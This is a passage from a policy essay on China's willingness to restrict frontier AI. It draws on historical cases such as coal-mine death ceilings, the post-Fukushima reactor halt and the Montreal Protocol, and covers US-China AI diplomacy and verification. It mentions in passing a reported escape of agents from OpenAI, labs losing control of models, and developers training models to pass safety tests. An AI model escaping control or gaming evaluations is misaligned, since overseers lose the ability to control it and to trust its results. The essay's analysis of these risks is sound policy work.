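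Companies still have a plausible reason to concentrate on politics. They can fail a required assessment because of forbidden answers, but the 2025 standard does not require them to test for self-replication. A company with a small testing team will therefore spend its time on the 31 listed risks first. Regulators could change this by adding dangerous capabilities to the list. They have not, which suggests that they give such risks lower priority, although the planned safety benchmark for models could eventually fill the gap.

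Even a better list would leave gaps, because a laboratory could lose control of a model during training or internal use, before it offered any service that needed an assessment. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, though Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

Recall is also much less useful for models with published weights, which Chinese companies release more often than their American rivals. A regulator can order a company to take down a chatbot, but can't retrieve copies from thousands of private computers. TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot repair every copy of an open model and that users may remove its safeguards. The best time to intervene is therefore before a developer publishes the weights. But the duty to assess applies to services for the public,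 and publishing weights does not clearly count as one. A rule that delayed publication would also conflict with a strategy that Xi has personally endorsed. He promised in 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation, and Colville thinks this makes a reversal impossible. That is too strong, since governments do abandon policies.

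## How China has treated other risks in industries it needed for growth

China has not capped frontier AI, but it has restricted other activities that its economy needed. Since 2004 it has set quotas for deaths in coal mines, made power stations and factories cut pollution, stopped approving nuclear reactors, restricted lending to property developers and locked down whole cities against Covid. Each time, the leadership had to weigh growth against some danger, and its choices are better evidence than its statements about AI of what it will give up for safety.

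### Death ceilings in coal mines

China depended on coal, which supplied 72.5% of its energy in 2007 and still generated 61% of its electricity in 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Its coal mines were also very dangerous, with 30 times as many worker deaths per ton of coal in 2003 as South Africa's, according to Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015).

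In February 2004 the national work-safety regulator gave every province "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, including coal mine accidents. Officials in a province that exceeded its ceilings would find it harder to win promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reports that the regulator's head presented the scheme as a response to a worrying rise in severe, well-publicised accidents. The ceilings did not cap coal output, and provinces could decide how to reduce deaths. The national target for the first year was to cut deaths by only 2.5%.

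Reported accidental deaths of all kinds fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Road deaths made up nearly 80% of the total, so this figure is a poor guide to the trend in mining deaths. It may also overstate the actual decline.

Fisman and Wang tested whether officials had adjusted the figures by comparing each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 deaths and officials report honestly, about as many provinces should finish with 102 deaths as with 98, because officials can't control the last few accidents of the year. Instead, far more provinces finished just below their ceilings than just above them, in every category including coal. In most categories this pattern emerged only in the last quarter, but the coal figures already showed some sign of it by September.

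Officials had several ways to keep reported deaths down. A road victim who died more than seven days after the accident counted as a natural death, which gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. After one mine collapse, the company tried to force victims' families to keep quiet. The break in reported deaths at the ceiling was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to hide.

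Mines may have become safer as well. Some provinces went further and made city officials' promotion depend on safety. Fisman and Wang estimate that this roughly halved a province's chance of exceeding a ceiling, though the evidence is statistically weak. Their earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the usual rate. The difference was smaller where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting the targets. Those regulators may have become more willing to confront powerful companies, or more eager to hide deaths.

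The scheme was still in place more than a decade later, but the government stopped publishing the figures after 2012. Fisman and Wang point out that a central government that mainly wanted to limit dissent might be satisfied with falling numbers, regardless of actual conditions underground. A government concerned about legitimacy can therefore benefit from a safety rule that works badly, as long as the public doesn't find out.

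### Cutting smog

China could grow most cheaply by expanding coal-fired power, steel, cement and glass, but these industries also made its air some of the dirtiest in the world. For years the government had set pollution targets without enforcing them. It planned to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal, by 10% between 2000 and 2005, but they rose by 27%.

Environmental targets began to matter in 2006, when the government made some of them binding on governors and mayors, whose careers now depended partly on the results. The share of coal-fired power plants with pollution-control equipment rose from 10% in 2005 to 86% at the end of 2010, and officials closed about 70 gigawatts of small, inefficient plants. But some officials falsified data, some plants switched off their new equipment, and some closed factories secretly reopened.

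Alex Wang's *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* (2013) argues that China's leaders used environmental targets to protect their hold on power. Saving energy reduced the risk of power shortages, and closing small polluters helped large companies that could compete abroad. Cleaner air and water would also remove a cause of unrest. Official statistics recorded about 51,000 pollution disputes in 2005. Wang finds that leaders gave the environment priority mainly where it served growth or stability, and treated health as secondary.

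At least one senior official openly linked environmental protection to the Party's legitimacy. In 2004 Pan Yue, then a deputy head of the national environmental agency, warned against basing that legitimacy on GDP alone and proposed environmental protection as a way to avoid a legitimacy crisis. He observed that Western governments had survived serious economic crises because their right to rule did not depend entirely on the economy, which is close to Huntington's argument about elected governments.

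Wang's evidence covers the years before the worst smog. On 12 January 2013, Beijing recorded 993 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, particles small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream. This was about 40 times the World Health Organization's guideline at the time. The government introduced a national action plan that year, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution". Officials now had to meet PM2.5 targets, and automatic monitors at about 1,600 sites published hourly readings.

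Greenstone, He and colleagues (2021) found in *China's War on Pollution* that PM2.5 fell by about 41% between 2013 and 2018. The United States took at least a decade and two recessions to achieve similar reductions after its Clean Air Act. Because Chinese officials had tampered with earlier pollution data, the researchers compared the new official readings with those from American diplomatic missions in five Chinese cities and with satellite observations. Both also showed that the air had become cleaner. If the improvement lasted, it would add an estimated 2.7 years to the average Chinese life.

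The improvement has largely lasted. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* puts the fall in urban PM2.5 between 2013 and 2025 at over 60%, while the economy more than doubled. Particulate pollution rose by 3% in 2023, the first increase since 2014, according to AQLI's *China factsheet* (2025). China did not have to stop growing to clean its air, though the cleanup surely reduced output in some places.

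Greenstone and colleagues report that groundwater quality deteriorated between 2010 and 2017, while most of the major rivers they examined became cleaner. They attribute the difference to weaker regulation of groundwater, where pollution is less visible and technically harder to remove.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

A nuclear accident is the closest parallel to a frontier AI catastrophe, because China has not had a serious one. When the Fukushima plant in Japan failed in March 2011, China was planning to greatly expand nuclear power to supply its fast-growing coastal provinces, which were far from the coalfields. Official projections had risen to 70 to 80 gigawatts by 2020 and 200 gigawatts by 2030.

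Chinese experts had already warned that the nuclear industry was growing too fast. In January 2011 the State Council's research office advised the government to hold the 2020 target to 70 gigawatts and to build fewer reactors of older designs. It also said the nuclear safety regulator had only 1,000 staff and needed more than four times as many by 2020.

On 16 March, five days after the earthquake and tsunami that caused the accident, the State Council stopped approving new plants and ordered safety checks of existing ones. It also suspended four reactors that were about to be built, but builders kept working on the 26 already under construction. The halt lasted about 19 months, until the State Council approved a new safety plan in October 2012. Officials estimated that China would need to spend 80 billion yuan by 2015 on improving the safety of 41 reactors.

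China resumed approving nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, but on stricter terms. Yurman (2012) reported in *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects* that the government would build more slowly, only on the coast, and only with the most advanced designs. Before the accident, companies had expected to build 57 reactors of an older Chinese model, the CPR-1000, but the government approved no more of them.

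The restriction on inland plants has lasted much longer. Officials feared that an inland reactor could contaminate a river, or run short of cooling water in a drought. According to Enerdata's *China will resume approval for coastal nuclear projects*, the original rule applied from 2011 to 2015. In 2015 Focus Taiwan reported that 31 inland sites had passed preliminary reviews, which seemed to signal a restart. But Bernardi and Huang (2024) found in *China is building half of the world's new nuclear power* that the moratorium was still in place in August 2024.

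China meanwhile became the world's main builder of nuclear reactors. By the end of 2025 it had about 62 gigawatts of capacity in operation and another 43 under construction, and the new Five-Year Plan sets a target of 110 gigawatts by 2030. The State Council approved eight more reactors in July 2026. IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026) reports that China's capacity has now passed France's.

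Even so, the 2030 target is little more than half of the 200 gigawatts that planners projected before Fukushima. The accident does not explain the whole difference. Caixin's *China's Booming Nuclear Sector Lobbies for Green Vouchers to Ensure Profits* (2024) describes another complete freeze on approvals that began in 2016, well after the safety review. Wind and solar power have also expanded since then.

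A costly safety rule with no public anger or threat to the Party behind it would count against both the growth view and the control view. The nuclear halt is fairly close to such a rule. Five days was probably too short for public opposition to have forced the decision, and nobody suggested that a reactor could overthrow the Party. But leaders may have anticipated the anger that a Chinese Fukushima would cause, and the halt did little damage to growth. Nuclear power produced only about 5% of China's electricity even in 2023, so coal could make up for a delay.

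The research office's warning in January led to no recorded halt, but the accident in March led to one within days, even though it happened in another country. An AI disaster in the United States might therefore have a similar effect on China's leaders if it were as obvious and frightening as Fukushima. The escape of agents from OpenAI in July 2026 was not as obvious and frightening as that. Soon afterwards, TC260 cited reports of similar behaviour in its third safety framework, which is voluntary.

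### The "three red lines" for property

Property was much harder to restrict without damaging growth. At its peak, real estate accounted for more than a quarter of demand in the Chinese economy, according to *When Real Estate Stops Driving Growth* (Rogoff and Yang, 2026), and housing makes up about 70% of household wealth.

The government acted because it feared a financial crisis. Caixin's *Real Estate Is Biggest 'Gray Rhino' Threat to China's Financial System* (2020) quotes Guo Shuqing, then the chief banking regulator, who used the term for an obvious danger that people ignore. Loans linked to property made up 39% of all bank lending. In August 2020, soon after Guo had warned of property bubbles, regulators drew "three red lines" for developers. CKGSB's *China's Real Estate Problem* gives the limits:

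- liabilities below 70% of assets
- net debt below 100% of shareholders' equity
- at least enough cash to cover short-term debt

A developer that crossed the lines could borrow less. Suppose a developer has assets of 100 billion yuan and liabilities of 85 billion. If it can't raise new capital, then to reach the 70% limit it would have to sell half its assets and use the money to repay what it owes, leaving assets of 50 billion and liabilities of 35 billion. If many developers do this at once, prices fall, and each of them has to sell even more.

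Developers began running out of cash in mid-2021, leaving many families waiting for homes they had already paid for. Evergrande, once one of the largest developers, is now in liquidation. By late January 2026, 43 listed developers had defaulted on debts of 2.65 trillion yuan, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Beijing Refines Property Crisis Playbook to Contain Systemic Risks* (2026). Rogoff and Yang estimate that falling house prices have reduced household consumption by 2–4% of GDP.

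The rules were not the only cause of the slump. Rogoff and Yang found that cities that had built the most before the slump grew more slowly afterwards, and that housing investment had begun to drag on growth after 2019, before the red lines existed. In *A Tale of Two Countries* (2026), they accept that tighter policy might have triggered the downturn but see overbuilding as the deeper problem. A slump would probably have come anyway, perhaps later and from a higher peak.

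The government backed away from the policy without clearly announcing it. Some developers stopped reporting their debt ratios as early as 2023, according to The Edge Singapore. In January 2026 a publication run by the housing ministry reported that the policy had basically ended, according to The Star's *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge* (2026). By then officials were trying to revive the industry. Reuters (2026) lists support measures going back to 2023, and in January the authorities let banks extend loans for favoured projects by up to five years.

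This case fits the growth view poorly. In 2020, a year of very weak growth, regulators restricted the industry that contributed most to demand, based on a forecast and before any crash. But they may not have known how much growth they were giving up, and they loosened the rules once they found out. Officials who remember that experience might be slower to restrict another industry on the advice of experts.

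### Zero-Covid and its sudden end

China's Covid controls restricted the whole economy instead of one industry. For nearly three years, the government used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stop the virus from spreading, and justified the hardship by pointing to the lives saved. The economic damage was worst in 2022. *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (Lo and Tiberghien, 2022) reports that China's economy did worse than the rest of Asia that year for the first time since 1990.

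*Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that the controls saved about 1.48 million lives before December 2022. The estimate is based on internet searches about mourning and funerals, a method the researchers acknowledge is imprecise.

The government eased its Covid rules slightly on 11 November 2022. Two weeks later, a fire killed ten people in a locked-down residential building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022) reports that Covid barriers had made it hard to escape. Protests spread across the country within days, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of its controls.

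The protests may have sped up a change that had already begun. The Diplomat (2023) cites a person inside the health system who said that Beijing had planned to loosen the rules gradually after the Party congress in October. But after years of enforcing zero-Covid, local officials could easily take the first clear signal as permission to stop. South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* notes that Beijing has never admitted that the protests were a main reason for the change. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party School newspaper, told the paper that the protests were a major factor in speeding up the decision. The virus was also spreading despite the controls, so each lockdown was achieving less.

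China was badly prepared for the wave that followed because too few people had received booster vaccinations and few had immunity from earlier infections. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, estimate that 1.41 million people died. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* puts the toll at 1.87 million in two months, compared with an official figure of 60,000. The lowest national estimate in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, a systematic review, is about 713,000. The study of internet searches estimates that the zero-COVID policy saved 767,000 lives after accounting for the later deaths.

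The government imposed restrictions for three years to protect life, then dropped them within weeks, at the risk of hundreds of thousands of deaths. The controls were already failing, so the reversal does not show that the government had never cared about those lives. But it had no orderly way to lift the restrictions. The political scientist Patricia Thornton argues that the discontent behind the protests was predictable, and that the Party failed to act on its own warnings about such dangers.

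### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

The table compares the five cases on features that might affect whether a government imposes a restriction and keeps it. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Could the public see the harm? | Would people blame the central government? | Were there substitutes? | Could officials measure success? | Did foreign rivalry discourage limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
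| Coal-mine deaths | Large accidents, yes | Less than mine owners and local officials | Safer mining | Yes, but local officials could falsify the count | Little |
| Smog | Yes, daily | Yes | Filters and cleaner fuels | Yes, after automatic monitoring | Little |
| Nuclear accidents | Only abroad | Yes, since it approves every plant | Coal, and coastal sites | Partly, through inspections | Little |
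| Property debt | Not until developers defaulted | Yes | Few in the short term | Yes, through debt ratios | Little |
| Covid | Yes | Yes | Vaccination, but too few boosters | Infections more easily than deaths | Some, over prestige |
| Frontier AI | Mostly not yet | Probably, unless the AI is foreign | Existing models, for many uses | Poorly | Strongly |

Five cases cannot establish a rule. If each of the five features is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and five cases cover at most five of them, so almost any outcome will seem to have an explanation. China also restricted something in all five cases. Dangers that its leaders noticed and ignored would make a fairer comparison, but fewer records of them exist. Choosing different cases could also change the conclusions. In the platform crackdown, for example, regulators accepted enormous losses even though no deadly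 accident had prompted them to act.

Contrasts within a single case are more reliable because more of the circumstances stay the same. The same government cleaned the air while groundwater got worse, which suggests that the visibility of harm matters. But groundwater is also harder to clean and monitor. *Symbolic Legitimacy*, a law article on China's environmental reforms, similarly distinguishes air pollution from soil pollution, where there is more uncertainty. Loss of control over AI is closer to groundwater pollution than to smog, because researchers at a laboratory might see warning signs for years while the public saw only a useful product.

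After a mining accident, China's central government can punish the mine's owner and local officials and present itself as the workers' protector. It couldn't distance itself from zero-Covid this way because it had claimed credit for the policy. The leadership has also tied itself closely to AI through the AI Plus initiative, so people would probably blame it for a disaster caused by a Chinese model. If an American model caused the disaster, the leadership could blame the United States.

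Some restrictions lasted partly because substitutes were available. A power station with filters still produces electricity, and a reactor can go on the coast instead of beside a river. But nothing could quickly replace the demand that property had supplied. AI falls between these cases. Existing models could serve most users during a delay, but a laboratory trying to catch up with an American competitor has no obvious alternative to building a better model.

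The risks of frontier AI are especially hard to measure. Regulators could read a property company's debt ratio from its accounts, and automatic monitors made pollution figures difficult to fake. No comparable instrument measures how likely an AI system is to escape control. An official could set a maximum score on a test, but AI developers might train their models to pass it, much as provincial officials finished the year just below their death ceilings.

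Frontier AI differs from the other cases most clearly because of international rivalry. If China restrains its AI development, its leaders may fear both that a rival will move ahead and that the rival's system will cause the disaster their restraint was meant to prevent. Delaying a Chinese nuclear plant did not give France a weapon or a permanent lead, and another country's dirty air could not undo the benefits of cleaning China's.

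### Why a ruler might restrict reactors more readily than AI

The restriction condition expresses these differences numerically. The ruler adopts a rule if the loss it avoids (p × r × d) exceeds the loss from slower growth (c). The chance of the event, p, was effectively 100% for smog and mine deaths because the harm was already occurring, but it is much lower for a nuclear accident or an AI disaster. All the figures below are invented.

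| Restriction | p | r | d (points) | Loss avoided (points) | c (points) | Does the ruler restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog controls | 100% | 40% | 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Halt to nuclear approvals | 5% | 60% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Property debt limits, as first expected | 20% | 50% | 20 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Property debt limits, after the defaults | 20% | 50% | 20 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Broad limit on frontier AI | 5% | 20% | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
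| Narrow limit on frontier AI | 5% | 15% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |

The ruler in this example thinks a nuclear accident and an AI disaster are equally likely and equally damaging, but halts nuclear approvals and rejects the broad limit on AI. That limit removes less of the risk, because foreign laboratories could still cause a disaster and officials can't easily tell which models are dangerous. It also reduces growth more, because the ruler expects AI to replace older sources of growth. Fear alone would not change the decision, because even if an AI disaster were certain to end the ruler's hold on power (d = 100 points), the limit would save 1 point and lose 1 point.

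As in the property case, a ruler acts on an expected value of c and may discover the real one later. Regulators could then drop an AI limit they had adopted in good faith, even if it was working, because a slowdown in investment is easier to notice than a disaster that the limit prevented. The value of c can also rise because the public turns against the restriction itself, as happened with zero-Covid. A limit on training frontier models would be unlikely to cause street protests, because it would not confine people to their homes.

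China kept building nuclear plants, but for many years it did not build them inland, where a leak could contaminate a major river. A similarly narrow limit on AI might forbid agents to run power grids without human approval, or delay publication of the weights of the most capable models, while leaving most other uses alone. A government that needs growth would find such a rule easier to maintain than a general slowdown.

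It would also be harder to draw in the right place. Inspectors can see whether a reactor stands beside a river, but they may not know a model is dangerous until someone has trained it. A laboratory could also lose control of a model built for a permitted purpose.

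## Would a government dependent on growth accept and keep an AI safety agreement?

A government that rejects a limit on AI because foreign laboratories could still cause a disaster might accept the same limit if it also bound those laboratories. But signing the agreement, obeying it, and letting others check its compliance would be three separate decisions.

Signing a vague agreement doesn't slow growth and may bring prestige, because citizens see their leader negotiating as an equal with the other great power. The bigger obstacle to signing is the fear of appearing weak. The Chinese Communist Party claims credit for ending a century of humiliation by foreigners, so it can't easily sign terms that seem designed to keep China behind.

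A government's dependence on growth matters more when it has to comply with an agreement than when it signs one. The economic losses recur every year, and many of them fall on companies and provinces that had no part in the negotiations. Verification would probably slow growth very little, but it could be the hardest part for a secretive government to accept. Foreign inspectors might learn how advanced its laboratories are, and citizens might see the inspections as a humiliation.

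### Why a shared limit can be acceptable

Thompson describes an argument often heard in the United States: America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, each government's refusal to slow down gives the other a reason to refuse.

The restriction condition shows how an agreement could help. In the first section's example, a ruler limiting AI alone could remove only 20% of an expected loss of 3 points. That reduced the expected loss by 0.6 points, but the ruler lost 1 point from slower growth. Suppose a rival's limit would remove another 30% of the original expected loss. If both countries limit AI, the expected loss falls by 1.5 points. Slower growth may also do less damage because the rival is no longer pulling ahead, so suppose the ruler loses only 0.6 points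 from it. The ruler is then 0.9 points better off than if neither country limited AI.

A ruler would do even better by secretly ignoring the agreement. The rival's restraint would save the ruler 0.9 points, and taking the lead might add, say, another 0.5. These invented numbers give the following results for the ruler, compared with having no agreement.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival cheats |
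|---|---|---|
| Ruler keeps the limit | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Ruler cheats | +1.4 | 0 |

The ruler gets a higher payoff by cheating whatever the rival does, so signing an agreement does little by itself to make the ruler comply. If the agreement collapses whenever either side is caught cheating, leaving both with a payoff of 0, the ruler will keep to the limit only if the chance of being caught is above about 36%.

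If the ruler depends twice as much on growth, the loss from obeying and the gain from taking the lead both double. Obeying still leaves the ruler 0.3 points better off than having no agreement, but cheating is now worth 1.9 points, and the chance of being caught has to exceed 84% to deter it. A government that depends heavily on growth might therefore sign willingly and still need much closer checking than other governments.

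### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

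The Geneva channel ended after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames its staffing, because general diplomats ran it and neither side brought people with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Staffing may explain why the talks achieved so little, but the channel might have ended even with better staffing, since new presidents often drop their predecessors' projects.

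AI talks returned to the agenda at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The Chinese commerce ministry later said the first session had taken place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This arrangement made officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for the AI safety talks too. That could help if China wants something in return for restraint, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

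### The reaction to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. He also wanted the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to prevent Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their output. Under his plan, American companies would use the lead this preserved to slow down safely, and a global agreement would follow.

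China's foreign ministry called this "fear-mongering". The commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The title comes from a commentary in the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper.

The newspaper also quoted experts who agreed. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei admitted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet proposed to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A later Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that no company will slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Ma is describing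 the temptation to cheat shown in the table above.

A state newspaper chooses experts who support the official position, so these quotations are poor evidence of what Chinese specialists generally think. For *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) used a wider range of sources, consisting of official statements, technology and business media, and their conversations with people in Chinese AI policy. They found scepticism about pacing but not outright rejection. Many sceptics distrusted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan was feasible. Some influential people told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

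Sheehan and Zhuang also noticed that earlier calls for pacing had caused no official outcry. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had said publicly that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government said little. Ministries reacted within days when Amodei's essay combined the proposal with chip controls and described the Party as an authoritarian adversary. This suggests officials objected mainly to the way he treated China, though his essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements.

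Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, also think the rejection reflects geopolitics and may not last. Singer says it comes partly from fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. Singer expects that China's position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Others in China reject pacing for reasons that don't depend on who proposes it. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Gao, a senior adviser, was stating the growth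 view almost in full, and better wording in an American proposal would not answer it.

### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after the essay appeared. President Trump had already dismissed calls for controls, writing that the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)). Before the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

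The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". Governments that describe an agreement in the same words are more likely to understand it the same way.

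Describing U.S. goals for the talks in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But by the middle of that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

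An incident channel is easy for a growth-dependent government to accept because it doesn't slow anyone's development, but using it could be harder. If Beijing warned Washington about an escaped Chinese model, it would be admitting a failure, and the news might reach Chinese citizens. The Party might therefore wait until it was sure the problem was serious, by which time the warning would be less useful. American officials would also have a reason to delay, since a warning could reveal what the most advanced unreleased American models could do.

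*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, notes that neither the United States nor China agreed in Washington to slow anything down. After the summit, Trump said he still intended to outpace China.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments described the results differently. Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi's remarks without calling them an agreement.

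| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control | For major military actions | AI should always remain under human control |
| Joint action | "Joint guardrails", with no details | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Limits on frontier AI | None | None |

Trump's position was unclear. On the day of the meeting he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said a day later that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

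The missing sentence about military decisions makes the commitment harder to enforce, because China could later deploy an autonomous weapon and say it had never made such a promise. Bessent may still have been right, since governments choose what to publish after a summit. SCSP finds little sign in the Chinese army's public doctrine that the army wants restraint, so the leadership may have had domestic reasons to keep any promise quiet.

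Neither account describes any measure that would limit a company's computing power, delay the release of a model, or give foreigners access to a laboratory. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This timing can't have reassured Chinese leaders who already suspect that safety talks are a way of holding China back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

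### China's own organisation

China has also proposed an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries in South Korea that autumn. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and technical standards.

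This kind of cooperation suits a government that needs both growth and prestige. Chinese companies could gain customers for their models, and citizens would see other countries coming to Shanghai to discuss the technology's future. China would also help write the rules, which would remove much of the government's fear of appearing weak. China would not have to limit its own laboratories, though an organisation with many members could later host negotiations on such limits. Those limits would probably have little effect unless the United States took part.

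### How China joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol offers a better test of whether China keeps agreements that restrict its industry. The 1987 treaty committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. China did not join at first, because it was about to supply hundreds of millions of households with their first refrigerator and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

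China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after the members had changed the terms. Developing countries got ten more years than rich countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. A new fund, paid for by rich countries, covered the extra costs of switching to substitutes, and China later received more than $1 billion from it. Staying out would also have limited China's trade, because members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

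In the restriction condition, the money and extra time reduced c, the damage from slower growth, and the participation of the main producers raised r, the share of the risk that the rule removed. Neither change required Chinese leaders to care more about the ozone layer. Amodei's plan reverses this order, since China would first lose access to chips and only later be invited to cooperate.

China stopped most CFC production in 2007, more than two years before its deadline. For several years the treaty appeared to be working.

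### The illegal CFC-11

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that atmospheric CFC-11 was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

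The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. In *Blowing It* (2018), it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. One company said local officials phoned before city inspections so that the factory could shut down in time.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used data from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and weather models traced the spikes back to their source. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least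 40–60% of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, so the source of the remainder is unknown.

The emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average in 2014–2017 and slightly less than before the violations. They suggested that prompt reporting and subsequent action by China's government and industry had prevented any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. Foam made with the illegal gas will still leak it for decades, causing some further damage.

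No evidence suggests that China's leaders wanted these violations. Cheap foam contributed almost nothing to national growth, and the scandal embarrassed a government that had boasted of its record. But a small workshop might make a profit only if it used the cheaper chemical, and a local official gained more from the workshop's jobs and taxes than from protecting the ozone layer. Local growth incentives were therefore enough to put China in breach of a treaty that its leaders had reasons to keep.

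### Verification without a telltale gas

Foreign scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 production without visiting Chinese factories because the gas blew across the sea to their instruments. China's leaders therefore never had to let in inspectors or reveal secrets. But production had probably continued for about five years by the time Montzka and colleagues published their findings. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but a laboratory could train many generations of AI models in the same time.

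It is very hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model that an agreement forbids or answering customers' questions. Satellites can find large data centres, and a centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but not of what the computing is for. To find that out, someone would have to inspect the computers, or the chips would have to record their own use in a way that their owner could not falsify.

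Leicht and Singer call such tools essential but admit that the science behind them is at an early stage. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies with access to their models, records and messages. The Chinese government reportedly took passports from some DeepSeek employees to protect secrets, so it would find it hard to give foreigners that access. The American government might be just as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

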